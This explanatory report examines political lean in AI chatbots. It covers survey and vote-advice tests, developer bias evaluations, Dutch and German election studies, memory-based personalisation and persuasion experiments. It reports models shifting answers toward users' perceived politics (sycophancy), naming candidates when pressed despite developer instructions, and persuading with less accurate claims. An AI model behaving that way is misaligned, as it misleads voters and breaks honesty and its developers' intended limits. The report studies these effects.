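A separate experiment found the same kind of shift with less ambiguous wording and newer models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of invented users, then asked the models questions from national election surveys. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

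Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. When researchers replaced phrases like "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the seven open-weight models changed sides in 16.9% of cases and three closed models in 4.2%. On multiple-choice questions, current models differed widely, with GPT-6 Luna changing sides in 20.9% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in at most 0.9%. A voter who asks about "rent control" might get a different answer from one who asks about "tenant protection".

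It is hard to describe a model by one fixed lean, because two models can have the same score on a standard test and advise a conservative user quite differently. Models also don't have a single tendency to adapt to users. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that those most easily swayed by a user's stated opinion were not necessarily the most easily swayed by the user's identity. Giving a model a persona through its instructions mainly changed its starting position and had little effect on how far users then moved it. A developer can therefore change a model's default lean without much changing how it adapts to users.

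Some of the lean remains even so, because most people don't announce their party before asking a question. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree, the answers stayed close to the default. The lean can also remain among users who do declare their politics. If half of them were progressive Democrats and half conservative Republicans, the models would be closer to Democrats on between 50% and 68% of the partisan questions, judging by the ranges in the table. The two groups would roughly cancel out for some models, while others would keep a smaller left lean.

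A model that adapts to its users could still shift votes if it misjudges what they would have chosen on their own. A voter who leaves a choice open may not fit their party's usual pattern. A conservative tenant might have supported the rent cap, but a model that knows only that she is conservative might advise her to vote no. Across many users, that would push votes towards party lines. It may not happen often in ordinary conversation, since Timoneda found that only Grok applied its guess about a user's politics to a new subject.

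### What readers notice and what developers test

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they could not on average distinguish from neutral.

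xAI came second for left slant. This was in May 2025, before the July edits to Grok's prompt, and PoliticsBench later tested a newer Grok by another method, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They do show how quickly a ranking of developers can go out of date.

Reader ratings are closer to real use than a questionnaire, because people judge the kind of answer they would get. An Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers recognised the slant. They would be less likely to notice an answer that sounded balanced but left out the best argument for one side. Hall acknowledges that readers may see a true statement as biased.

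OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test, which uses about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each from five political perspectives. An AI grader checks whether answers state political opinions as the model's own, cover one side better, amplify the user's anger, dismiss the user's view or refuse without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

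OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased. The test also leaves out web search, which many people rely on for news about candidates, and a GPT-5 model graded the answers.

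Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and GPT-5 without one, which may explain some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest.

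Claude graded the main test. Anthropic checked part of it with GPT-5 as the grader and got broadly similar results, except for Llama 4. Graders can disagree about whether an evasive answer is fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Newer models do better on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement was mostly on requests for funny stories with a political point and for help persuading someone.

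A model can score high on Anthropic's test and still lean strongly to one side. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a rent cap but recommend a no vote to everyone who asked. The test would detect a model that helps one side's campaigners more than the other's, which matters for speeches and petitions. Measuring which way a model leans by default requires a different test, in which the user asks what to do without stating a side.

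### Why a shared lean matters more

Rival developers' models are more alike politically than members of the same party. On the Smartvote questions, Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. There was no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones. However, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found closed models markedly more progressive than open ones on cultural questions.

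Current models' leanings extend beyond left and right. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and recorded which posts the models supported. Most models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Almost all the models supported posts from the Palestinian ruling party, though to different degrees.

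In the rent-cap example, advice from models that all tilt 20 points moves the vote by 0.2 points. If only one of five equally popular models had that tilt, the vote would move by 0.04 points. A lean that only one model has is also easier to find, because users can compare products and competitors gain by pointing out the difference. When every model leans the same way, switching to another company's model does little to avoid the lean.

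One firm's lean can still be more dangerous in a particular election. The firm can strengthen it overnight, as xAI showed with Grok, whereas a shared lean changes only as several companies retrain their models. A developer with most of the users could also change a result whatever its rivals did. But in a year when nobody is trying to steer a vote, the shared lean probably has more effect overall.

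Researchers only partly understand why models lean left. Studies that Barmettler reviews found that models are near the political centre after training on general text and move left during post-training. The people who rate answers may prefer liberal ones, or may reward a kind and inclusive tone that questionnaires count as liberal. Barmettler takes the similarity between Chinese and Western models as evidence that the original training text isn't the cause. But developers in both places train on much of the same internet text, which could also make their models similar. Khetan and Khetan compared two versions of Qwen to measure the effect of post-training and found almost no difference, 25.7 against 26.1. The comparison probably didn't isolate that effect, since the version they call "base" could already follow long instructions.

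None of these explanations requires a developer to want the lean, and a developer that doesn't want it can reduce it with little effort. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a short instruction to take a neutral stance made answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and readers trusted them more. Harrison reports Hall's warning that neutrality can favour the status quo. A ballot measure offers a choice between a change and the status quo, so training a model to be cautious about politics could replace its lean to the left with a lean towards no.

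## What chatbots recommend when voters state their preferences

A voter who states her preferences leaves a model less to infer. But if she says that she would pay higher taxes for better public services, the model still has to determine where each party stands, how much taxes matter to her compared with other issues, and which party fits her best. Those steps depend on the model's training and sources, so a developer can influence the advice even when the voter has described her politics in detail.

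### How a voting advice application finds a match

Voting advice applications, such as the Swiss Smartvote, also make recommendations from voters' stated preferences, but their method is published, which makes them a useful benchmark for chatbots. The two best-known Dutch ones, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask about 30 questions each. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat grew out of StemWijzer and compares a voter's responses on a list of statements with the parties' positions, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) explain in *Fact check*.

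Many of these tools look for the party whose positions are closest to the voter's, and some count a disagreement for more when the voter cares more about the issue. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a standard version of this rule, the salience-weighted distance:

congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. Perfect agreement gives a score of 0, and every disagreement lowers the score. The best match is the party with the highest score.

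Suppose a voter has to choose between two parties on two issues. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (1 = more services, 11 = lower taxes) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Immigration (1 = easier, 11 = more restricted) | 9 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Party A scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −15 and party B scores −(5 × 5 + 2 × 0) = −25, so the application recommends party A. If immigration mattered to her as much as taxes, party A would score −30 and party B −25, and the application would recommend party B even though her opinions were the same. A voter who tells a chatbot her opinions without ranking them leaves the model to choose the weights, and that choice alone can determine which party it recommends.

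The people who build these applications also affect the result when they select the statements, decide how to measure distance and, in some cases, judge where each party stands. But anyone can check those choices and recalculate a match. With a chatbot, neither the public nor regulators can work out why it gave a particular answer, Joost van der Burgt of the Dutch data protection authority told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien.

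Chatbots may reach people whom voting advice applications miss. Atkinson and Saproza cite research showing that the heaviest users of these applications are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the tools mostly serve people who need little help. Many people already have a chatbot on their phones and can ask it about whatever matters to them instead of working through a fixed list.

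### The Dutch test

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's Le Chat with the voting tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. According to Firstpost, the authority built voter profiles from these established tools, so it knew which party each profile should match. It gave the profiles to the chatbots and asked for the three best parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 profiles for each party in parliament, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties.

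*AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one unnamed chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when the profile matched them exactly. The liberal parties D66 and VVD also came first much less often than the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. D66 went on to win the election narrowly.

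Every party had the same number of profiles, so an accurate adviser would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 2 cases out of 15, or about 13%. The chatbots exceeded that by 43 points. This gap allows only a rough estimate of the tilt among real voters, who don't divide equally among 15 parties. If the chatbots recognised every profile that belonged to the two parties, they must also have sent them about 49% of all the other profiles. The two parties won just under 30% of the actual vote, so sending them 49% of the remaining 70% would give a combined tilt of about 35 points.

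If a tenth of voters asked a chatbot and a tenth of those copied its answer, a 35-point tilt would move 0.35% of the national vote to the two parties. One seat in the 150-seat parliament takes about 0.67%, so together they would gain roughly half a seat. Although the voters have stated their views, this calculation treats every choice as open because the model still determines which party fits those views. It also assumes real voters would describe themselves as fully as the profiles did.

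Van der Burgt compared the result to one party on each side taking all the votes in its part of the political spectrum. He suggested that a language model identifies which side a voter is on, picks a party that seems a safe choice there, and does not distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. The models that Miyazaki and Hall tested similarly recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning Japanese voters.

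Prominence probably explains part of this, since polls had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often. The authority's figures can't show whether the chatbots got the parties' positions wrong or got them right but matched them badly to voters' preferences. The test covers only the models available in autumn 2025.

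A chatbot with this pattern could look balanced on a left-right scale, because it favours one party on the left and one on the right. The parties between them would lose votes. In a country governed by coalitions, that could make a majority harder to form, even if neither the left nor the right gained at the other's expense.

Timing may add to the problem. De León, Votta and colleagues report that many people use voting tools only in the last days of a campaign, and they expect the same of chatbots. By then parties may have made promises that are missing from a model's training data, so a chatbot's advice would depend on whether it searches the web and what it finds.

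### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the opinions of real people. They used a survey from the German Longitudinal Election Study, conducted after the federal election of February 2025, and kept the 6,022 respondents who had voted. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes against social services, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the model these answers in tables of 20 people and told it to fill in the one party each person should vote for.

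The benchmark applied the distance formula to the same answers. It used seven parties' positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on numerical scales. Gemini chose the same party as the benchmark for just under 70% of the respondents.

When the researchers repeated the whole exercise with identical information, Gemini recommended a different party to 15% of respondents. These switches largely offset each other, so the totals for each party hardly changed. The differences from the benchmark were a correlated error, because they appeared in both runs and didn't cancel out across thousands of voters.

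Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while just under 15% said they had voted for it, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The benchmark, a published formula, recommended the AfD to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). About 5 points of the gap would therefore have arisen with any adviser that matched people on these three issues alone, as the formula does. The other 9 or 10 points come from Gemini's departure from the formula, and its developer could be expected to fix only that part.

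The 14 points may also be too high. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in the election, more than its share in the survey, so AfD voters either avoided the survey or didn't admit to their choice. If some respondents hid an AfD vote, Gemini's advice was closer to how they voted than it appears. This wouldn't affect the comparison with the benchmark, which uses only their opinions.

When Gemini recommended the wrong party, it usually chose one on the correct side of the left-right divide. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the benchmark matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the Social Democrats (SPD) to most of the people whom the benchmark matched with Die Linke, a party further left. It recommended Die Linke to under 2% of respondents, compared with 5% for the benchmark. The main exception was a sizeable group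 whom the benchmark matched with the SPD but to whom Gemini recommended the CDU/CSU.

Gemini also seldom recommended the BSW, a new party that combines left-wing economics with restrictions on immigration. A small tilt can decide whether a party like this enters parliament. German parties generally need 5% of the vote, and the BSW won 4.98% in 2025, fewer than 10,000 votes short. If a tenth of voters asked a model how to vote and a tenth of those followed its advice, a tilt of 2 percentage points against the BSW would lose the party about 10,000 votes.

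The result also shows that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor predictor of its advice. Leading models score left of centre when researchers ask for their own views, yet Gemini recommended the far right to more voters than a neutral formula did. Researchers who had only asked Gemini whether it agreed with the AfD's policies would probably have predicted the opposite.

### Why Gemini favoured the AfD

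Atkinson and Saproza can't identify the cause but suggest several possibilities. One is that the AfD may appear more often in the training data than small parties do, because it has received a lot of media and academic attention. That could explain why Gemini overlooked Die Linke and the BSW. It is a weaker explanation for the AfD's gains from the CDU/CSU, which is Germany's largest political force.

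Gemini may instead have followed the *directional* theory of voting, in which people prefer the party that takes their side most strongly, even if another party is closer to them. For a voter at 8 on the immigration scale, with one party at 8 and another at 11, the distance formula picks the first party, which agrees with her exactly. A directional rule picks the second, because it multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of 6 by the party's, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first party and 2 × 5 = 10 for the second. This rule would move voters from the CDU/CSU to the AfD, as Gemini did. But on taxes and services it should also have moved voters from the SPD to Die Linke, and Gemini did the reverse.

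A third possibility is that Gemini placed the parties differently from the experts. If it rated the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, it would have recommended the AfD to more opponents of immigration. This seems the most likely explanation of the right-wing parties' results, since earlier research that Atkinson and Saproza cite found that language models have difficulty reproducing German parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat. Researchers could easily check this by asking Gemini to place each party on the three scales and putting its answers into the formula. If the formula then produced the extra AfD recommendations, the cause would be how Gemini places the parties.

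### Whether the voters would have gained

For just over half of the respondents, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their own positions than the party they had voted for. Just over a third had already voted for the recommended party, and for about 12% the recommended party was further away. The average gain from following Gemini would have been 7.84 on the congruence scale, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. For 32% of respondents, the formula would have found a closer party than Gemini did.

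The comparison with actual votes is an easy test to pass, because people don't vote only on taxes, immigration and climate. They also vote on pensions, defence, the candidates' honesty and which parties they trust to govern. The AfD carries a stigma for many Germans, and some voters punished the FDP for its part in the previous government. Any adviser that considers only those three issues will therefore tend to match voters' views on them better than their actual votes do. Atkinson and Saproza recognise this and call the measure an initial test. The comparison shows that Gemini can roughly do the job of a voting advice application, but it doesn't show that half of German voters chose the wrong party.

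The gain was 43% higher for respondents with the lowest interest in politics than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. Gemini's recommendations fell short of the formula's by about the same amount at every level of interest and education, so these groups didn't get better advice. Less interested voters gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated positions.

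Voters who don't know where the parties stand have more to gain from Gemini's advice than those who follow politics closely and lose little by ignoring it. They would also find it harder to recognise a bad recommendation or notice that Gemini keeps favouring the AfD.

The study's results are hard to apply to ordinary conversations for several reasons. Few people would rate their opinions from 1 to 11 and weight them, and a model might do worse with a vaguer description. Gemini also processed 20 people at once, so one person's row could have affected another's, and it had no earlier conversations with any of them. Atkinson and Saproza tested only one model. They list the party each person had voted for among the columns in the data files, although they write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini did receive that column, it doesn't seem to have mattered much,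 because Gemini named a different party for nearly two thirds of the respondents.

### Chatbots that work from party programmes

Some developers have tried to combine the two kinds of tool. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, answers questions from sources such as party manifestos. It tells users when it can't find a party's position, and it presents a manifesto's contents as the party's claims. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that users can still push it towards biased answers if they try hard enough.

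Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped build a more restricted chatbot, which explains the statements and difficult terms in a Dutch voting tool. Researchers write all of its answers in advance, so no language model can bias them while a voter is using it. Voters need such explanations. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, points out that a Wahl-O-Mat user who doesn't understand 10 of its 38 statements may click at random. The formula would then compute an exact match from meaningless answers.

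In the United States, where a ballot can include dozens of local races, no comparable database covers every candidate. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election assistants should ideally rely on a curated and verified database instead of the open internet. He said it would be unfair to compare a chatbot with a perfectly informed voter, because most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but he now thinks chatbots are becoming more accurate.

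### When a chatbot declines to choose

A tilt in a chatbot's recommendations can affect voters only if the chatbot makes them, and developers have often told their models not to recommend anyone. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". But Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested usually named a party when pressed directly.

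How a user asks seems to matter a great deal. In Barmettler's Swiss test, a Gemini model refused 98% of the time when asked to vote yes or no on a referendum, while Gemini 3 Flash filled in a column of party names for thousands of Germans. The two cases involved different model versions as well as different tasks. A model trained to avoid political opinions may treat a spreadsheet of survey answers as data processing rather than a request for an opinion.

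The 2026 audit by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project came closer to ordinary use, asking ChatGPT questions such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Of the 576 answers, 2 were outright recommendations, or about one in 300. But the questions came from a fixed list, so nobody pressed ChatGPT after an evasive reply. When NPR pressed chatbots before the same midterms, they did produce lists of candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes a voter who got Claude to name a candidate for mayor once she had stated her preferences.

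Even if chatbots rarely give a recommendation on the first attempt, a user who keeps asking may still get one. People who keep asking are probably also more inclined to use the answer. An audit that asks only once may therefore understate how often chatbots give recommendations to the voters most likely to follow them.

A chatbot can also influence a voter's choice without recommending anyone, by leaving candidates out of its answer. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A voter who relies on such a list can't pick a candidate who isn't on it. If 3% of the model's users would otherwise have supported a missing candidate, the tilt against that candidate can reach 3 points. That is much smaller than the tilt towards the AfD, but the candidate would lose all of their support among those users.

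### What changes when the model remembers the user

Most tests of voting advice use a fresh account or a developer interface, so the model has only what the researcher types. Ordinary users have often told their assistant about their job, family, religion and money worries over months of conversation. ChatGPT's memory system summarises those conversations and can draw on them even if the user never asked it to remember them.

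Fortune (2025) describes a study conducted during the 2024 campaign in which models' election answers changed, to varying degrees, when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The Princeton audit later tested whether something similar happens when users declare nothing and the model relies on its memory.

The 160 participants sent each question four times from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so if a user's two answers without memory differ by half a point, a half-point difference between an answer with memory and one without it is not evidence that memory had an effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference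 between answers in the same setting from the difference between answers in the two settings.

Turning memory on added about 0.1 points of difference on this seven-point scale. On average, the answers also moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point and the rest staying the same. This shift was largest for questions about the news. ChatGPT used much the same sources and tone with memory on, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

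Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) with memory off, but with memory on ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated that answer −3. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about the Senate race and drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. Personalisation had removed a slant towards the Democrats, and a Republican might reasonably consider the personalised answer fairer.

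Both outright recommendations in the audit occurred with memory on. That could easily be chance, since if recommendations were equally likely with memory on or off, both would occur with it on a quarter of the time. The findings are preliminary, and the participants came from only five states. Another group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is studying how election answers vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the group's researchers told the New York Times it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

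Unlike Gemini's tilt towards the AfD, a slant towards each user's own party cancels out in the result if equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask ChatGPT and the slants are equally strong. Most partisans would have voted for their own party anyway. If 8% of a party's supporters were planning to vote for the other side, personalised advice could raise the party's vote share among its supporters by at most 8 points, and only if it persuaded every one of those voters. The ratings can't show how many it would persuade, because they measure only the slant of an answer.

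Personalisation matters most for voters who don't fit their party. If ChatGPT had learned from earlier chats only that Adam Johnson, the West Virginian with the midterm ballot, usually votes Republican, it might have emphasised the strengths of the Republicans he was trying to avoid. He could prevent this by stating his rule in the question, as he did, or by turning memory off. Even with memory off, the Princeton researchers note, a model can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

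## How far people follow political advice from an AI

A slanted answer changes a result only if some people vote differently because of it. To test this, researchers ask people about their opinions or voting plans before and after they talk with a model. In some experiments, researchers instruct the model to argue for one side. In others, the model has a lean that users aren't told about, or it is meant to be neutral. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about a rent cap will usually get an answer of one of these last two kinds. Experiments on deliberate persuasion give an idea of how much a developer could achieve if it tried.

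### Models that try to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, told AFP that about one in 25 Americans changed who they said they would vote for, compared with roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles. The American effect was probably smaller because most voters had formed a firm view of Trump years earlier.

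Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A warning may make people more resistant, but people in a study may also listen to arguments they would ignore at home, so the result could be biased in either direction.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of three experiments, versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

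Post-training affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as current ones would be 3.2 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. A developer can therefore make its model noticeably more persuasive in a routine update. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values did. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points.

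The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often. Instructions to use facts lowered the newer version's accuracy from 78% to 62%. The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive, since a Llama model told to make things up made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to run short of true ones. Correcting the errors might therefore leave most of the effect in place.

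*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled and highly motivated humans, including elite debaters, across four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The paper warns that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. A developer decides who gets access to its best model, and could also use that model for its own causes.

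### Models with a lean that users don't know about

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of their first questions asked what the topic was, and only 6% asked for the model's opinion. Participants still moved towards the model's lean in five of the eight comparisons with the neutral version, including three of the four in which the model leaned towards the other party. The exception among those four was Republicans who used the liberal version on topics that liberals usually support. On those topics, even the neutral version had moved people in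 a liberal direction, which left little room for the biased version to move them further.

Participants then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. These changes are measured from each person's first draft, so part of the shift might have happened with any adviser, but most of the differences from the neutral version were statistically significant. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it.

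While Fisher and colleagues created the bias on purpose, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested the lean that models already had. When Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, 695 registered voters discussed the two candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and a control group of 240 others wrote down their own thoughts. Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three favoured Biden, even when talking with Trump's supporters. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

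A stronger tilt didn't always have a stronger effect. Llama favoured Biden most and moved undecided voters most, but it moved Trump supporters least, and some of them complained about its tilt. GPT-4 had the weakest tilt and moved Trump supporters by 3.3 points. The follow rate can evidently fall as the tilt grows, so combining the tilt from one study with the follow rate from another is risky.

These models are long out of date, but a later experiment had a similar result. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. They consider this at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising.

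### Models that try to be neutral

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, or chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and their answers on American political issues moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts movement in both directions, and people rarely answer a question identically twice, so the net effect on a vote would be much smaller.

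The researchers compared these changes with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both settings, which suggests that some of the models' influence came from informing people. However, only deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. The formula does not distinguish good influence from bad, so if accurate information makes more people support a rent cap, it counts that as a tilt too.

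The six models had similar effects, with no significant overall difference between them, as one would expect if rival developers' models share a lean.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, is the closest test to real voting. Before the November 2024 election, they recruited 1,463 people in California and assigned each a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could question a chatbot that drew only on the official voter guide, and the others got the guide. Chatbot users answered 13.7 percentage points more of the detailed questions correctly and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. After the election, the researchers asked people how they had voted and found no clear effect on turnout or on support for the measures.

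The experiment is weak evidence that neutral chatbots leave votes unchanged. Only 913 people completed the final survey, about 456 in each group, so the margin of error on the difference in their votes is roughly 6.5 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of 3 or 4 points. Both groups also had the same information, so the experiment tested the format more than the content.

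In another experiment, Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested a neutral chatbot with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who supported no party (described in Macdonald, 2026). It improved their knowledge of the parties' positions on issues they cared about by about 13 percentage points, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they planned to vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that a similar tool made people in California and Texas more likely to say they would vote. A neutral tool could therefore affect an election result if it mobilised one side's supporters more than the other's.

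### Why points on a scale aren't votes

Suppose 100 voters rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 100, and those above 50 vote yes. If they all start at 48 and a chatbot raises each rating by four points, all 100 votes change from no to yes. If half start at 5 and half at 90, the same increase changes no votes.

| Experiment | Movement on a 100-point scale | Change in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US (The Star) | Almost 4 points among Trump supporters | About 1 in 25 people changed their stated vote |
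| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland (The Star) | Up to 10 points among opposition supporters | About 1 in 10 changed their stated vote |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 8.6 to 11.8 points for leading models | Measured opinions on issues only |
| Potter and colleagues | 1.5 to 2.3 points | Biden's stated lead grew by 3.9 points |
| Ash and colleagues | Not applicable | No clear effect on reported votes |

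In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, Biden's lead grew more than his average support because many of the participants who moved had started at exactly 50, the middle of the scale. About 24% of undecided participants moved to Biden, while only 4.2% of Trump's supporters left him. Someone who went from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter, although such a slight preference could easily disappear.

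### From a conversation to an election result

Potter and colleagues' result suits the formula best because their models had no instructions to persuade and participants stated a preference between two candidates. The conversion has four steps.

1. Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, a gain of 3.9 points, or 39 votes per 1,000 participants.
2. This gain already reflects both how far the models leaned and how often people followed them. It therefore replaces f × t, and multiplying it by the tilt again would count the tilt twice.
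3. Suppose 10% of voters have such a conversation and half of them leave the choice open. The lead in the whole electorate then changes by 10% × 50% × 3.9, or about 0.2 points.
4. If 40% of the effect remains on election day, the change is about 0.08 points, or 7,800 votes out of ten million.

The rent-cap example assumed a follow rate of 10% and a tilt of 20 points, which would change the lead by 4 points among users who leave the choice open. The experiment's 3.9 points are almost the same, so those assumptions were reasonable for advice. But the experiment can't separate the follow rate from the tilt, because a follow rate of 40% and a tilt of 5 points would give the same result.

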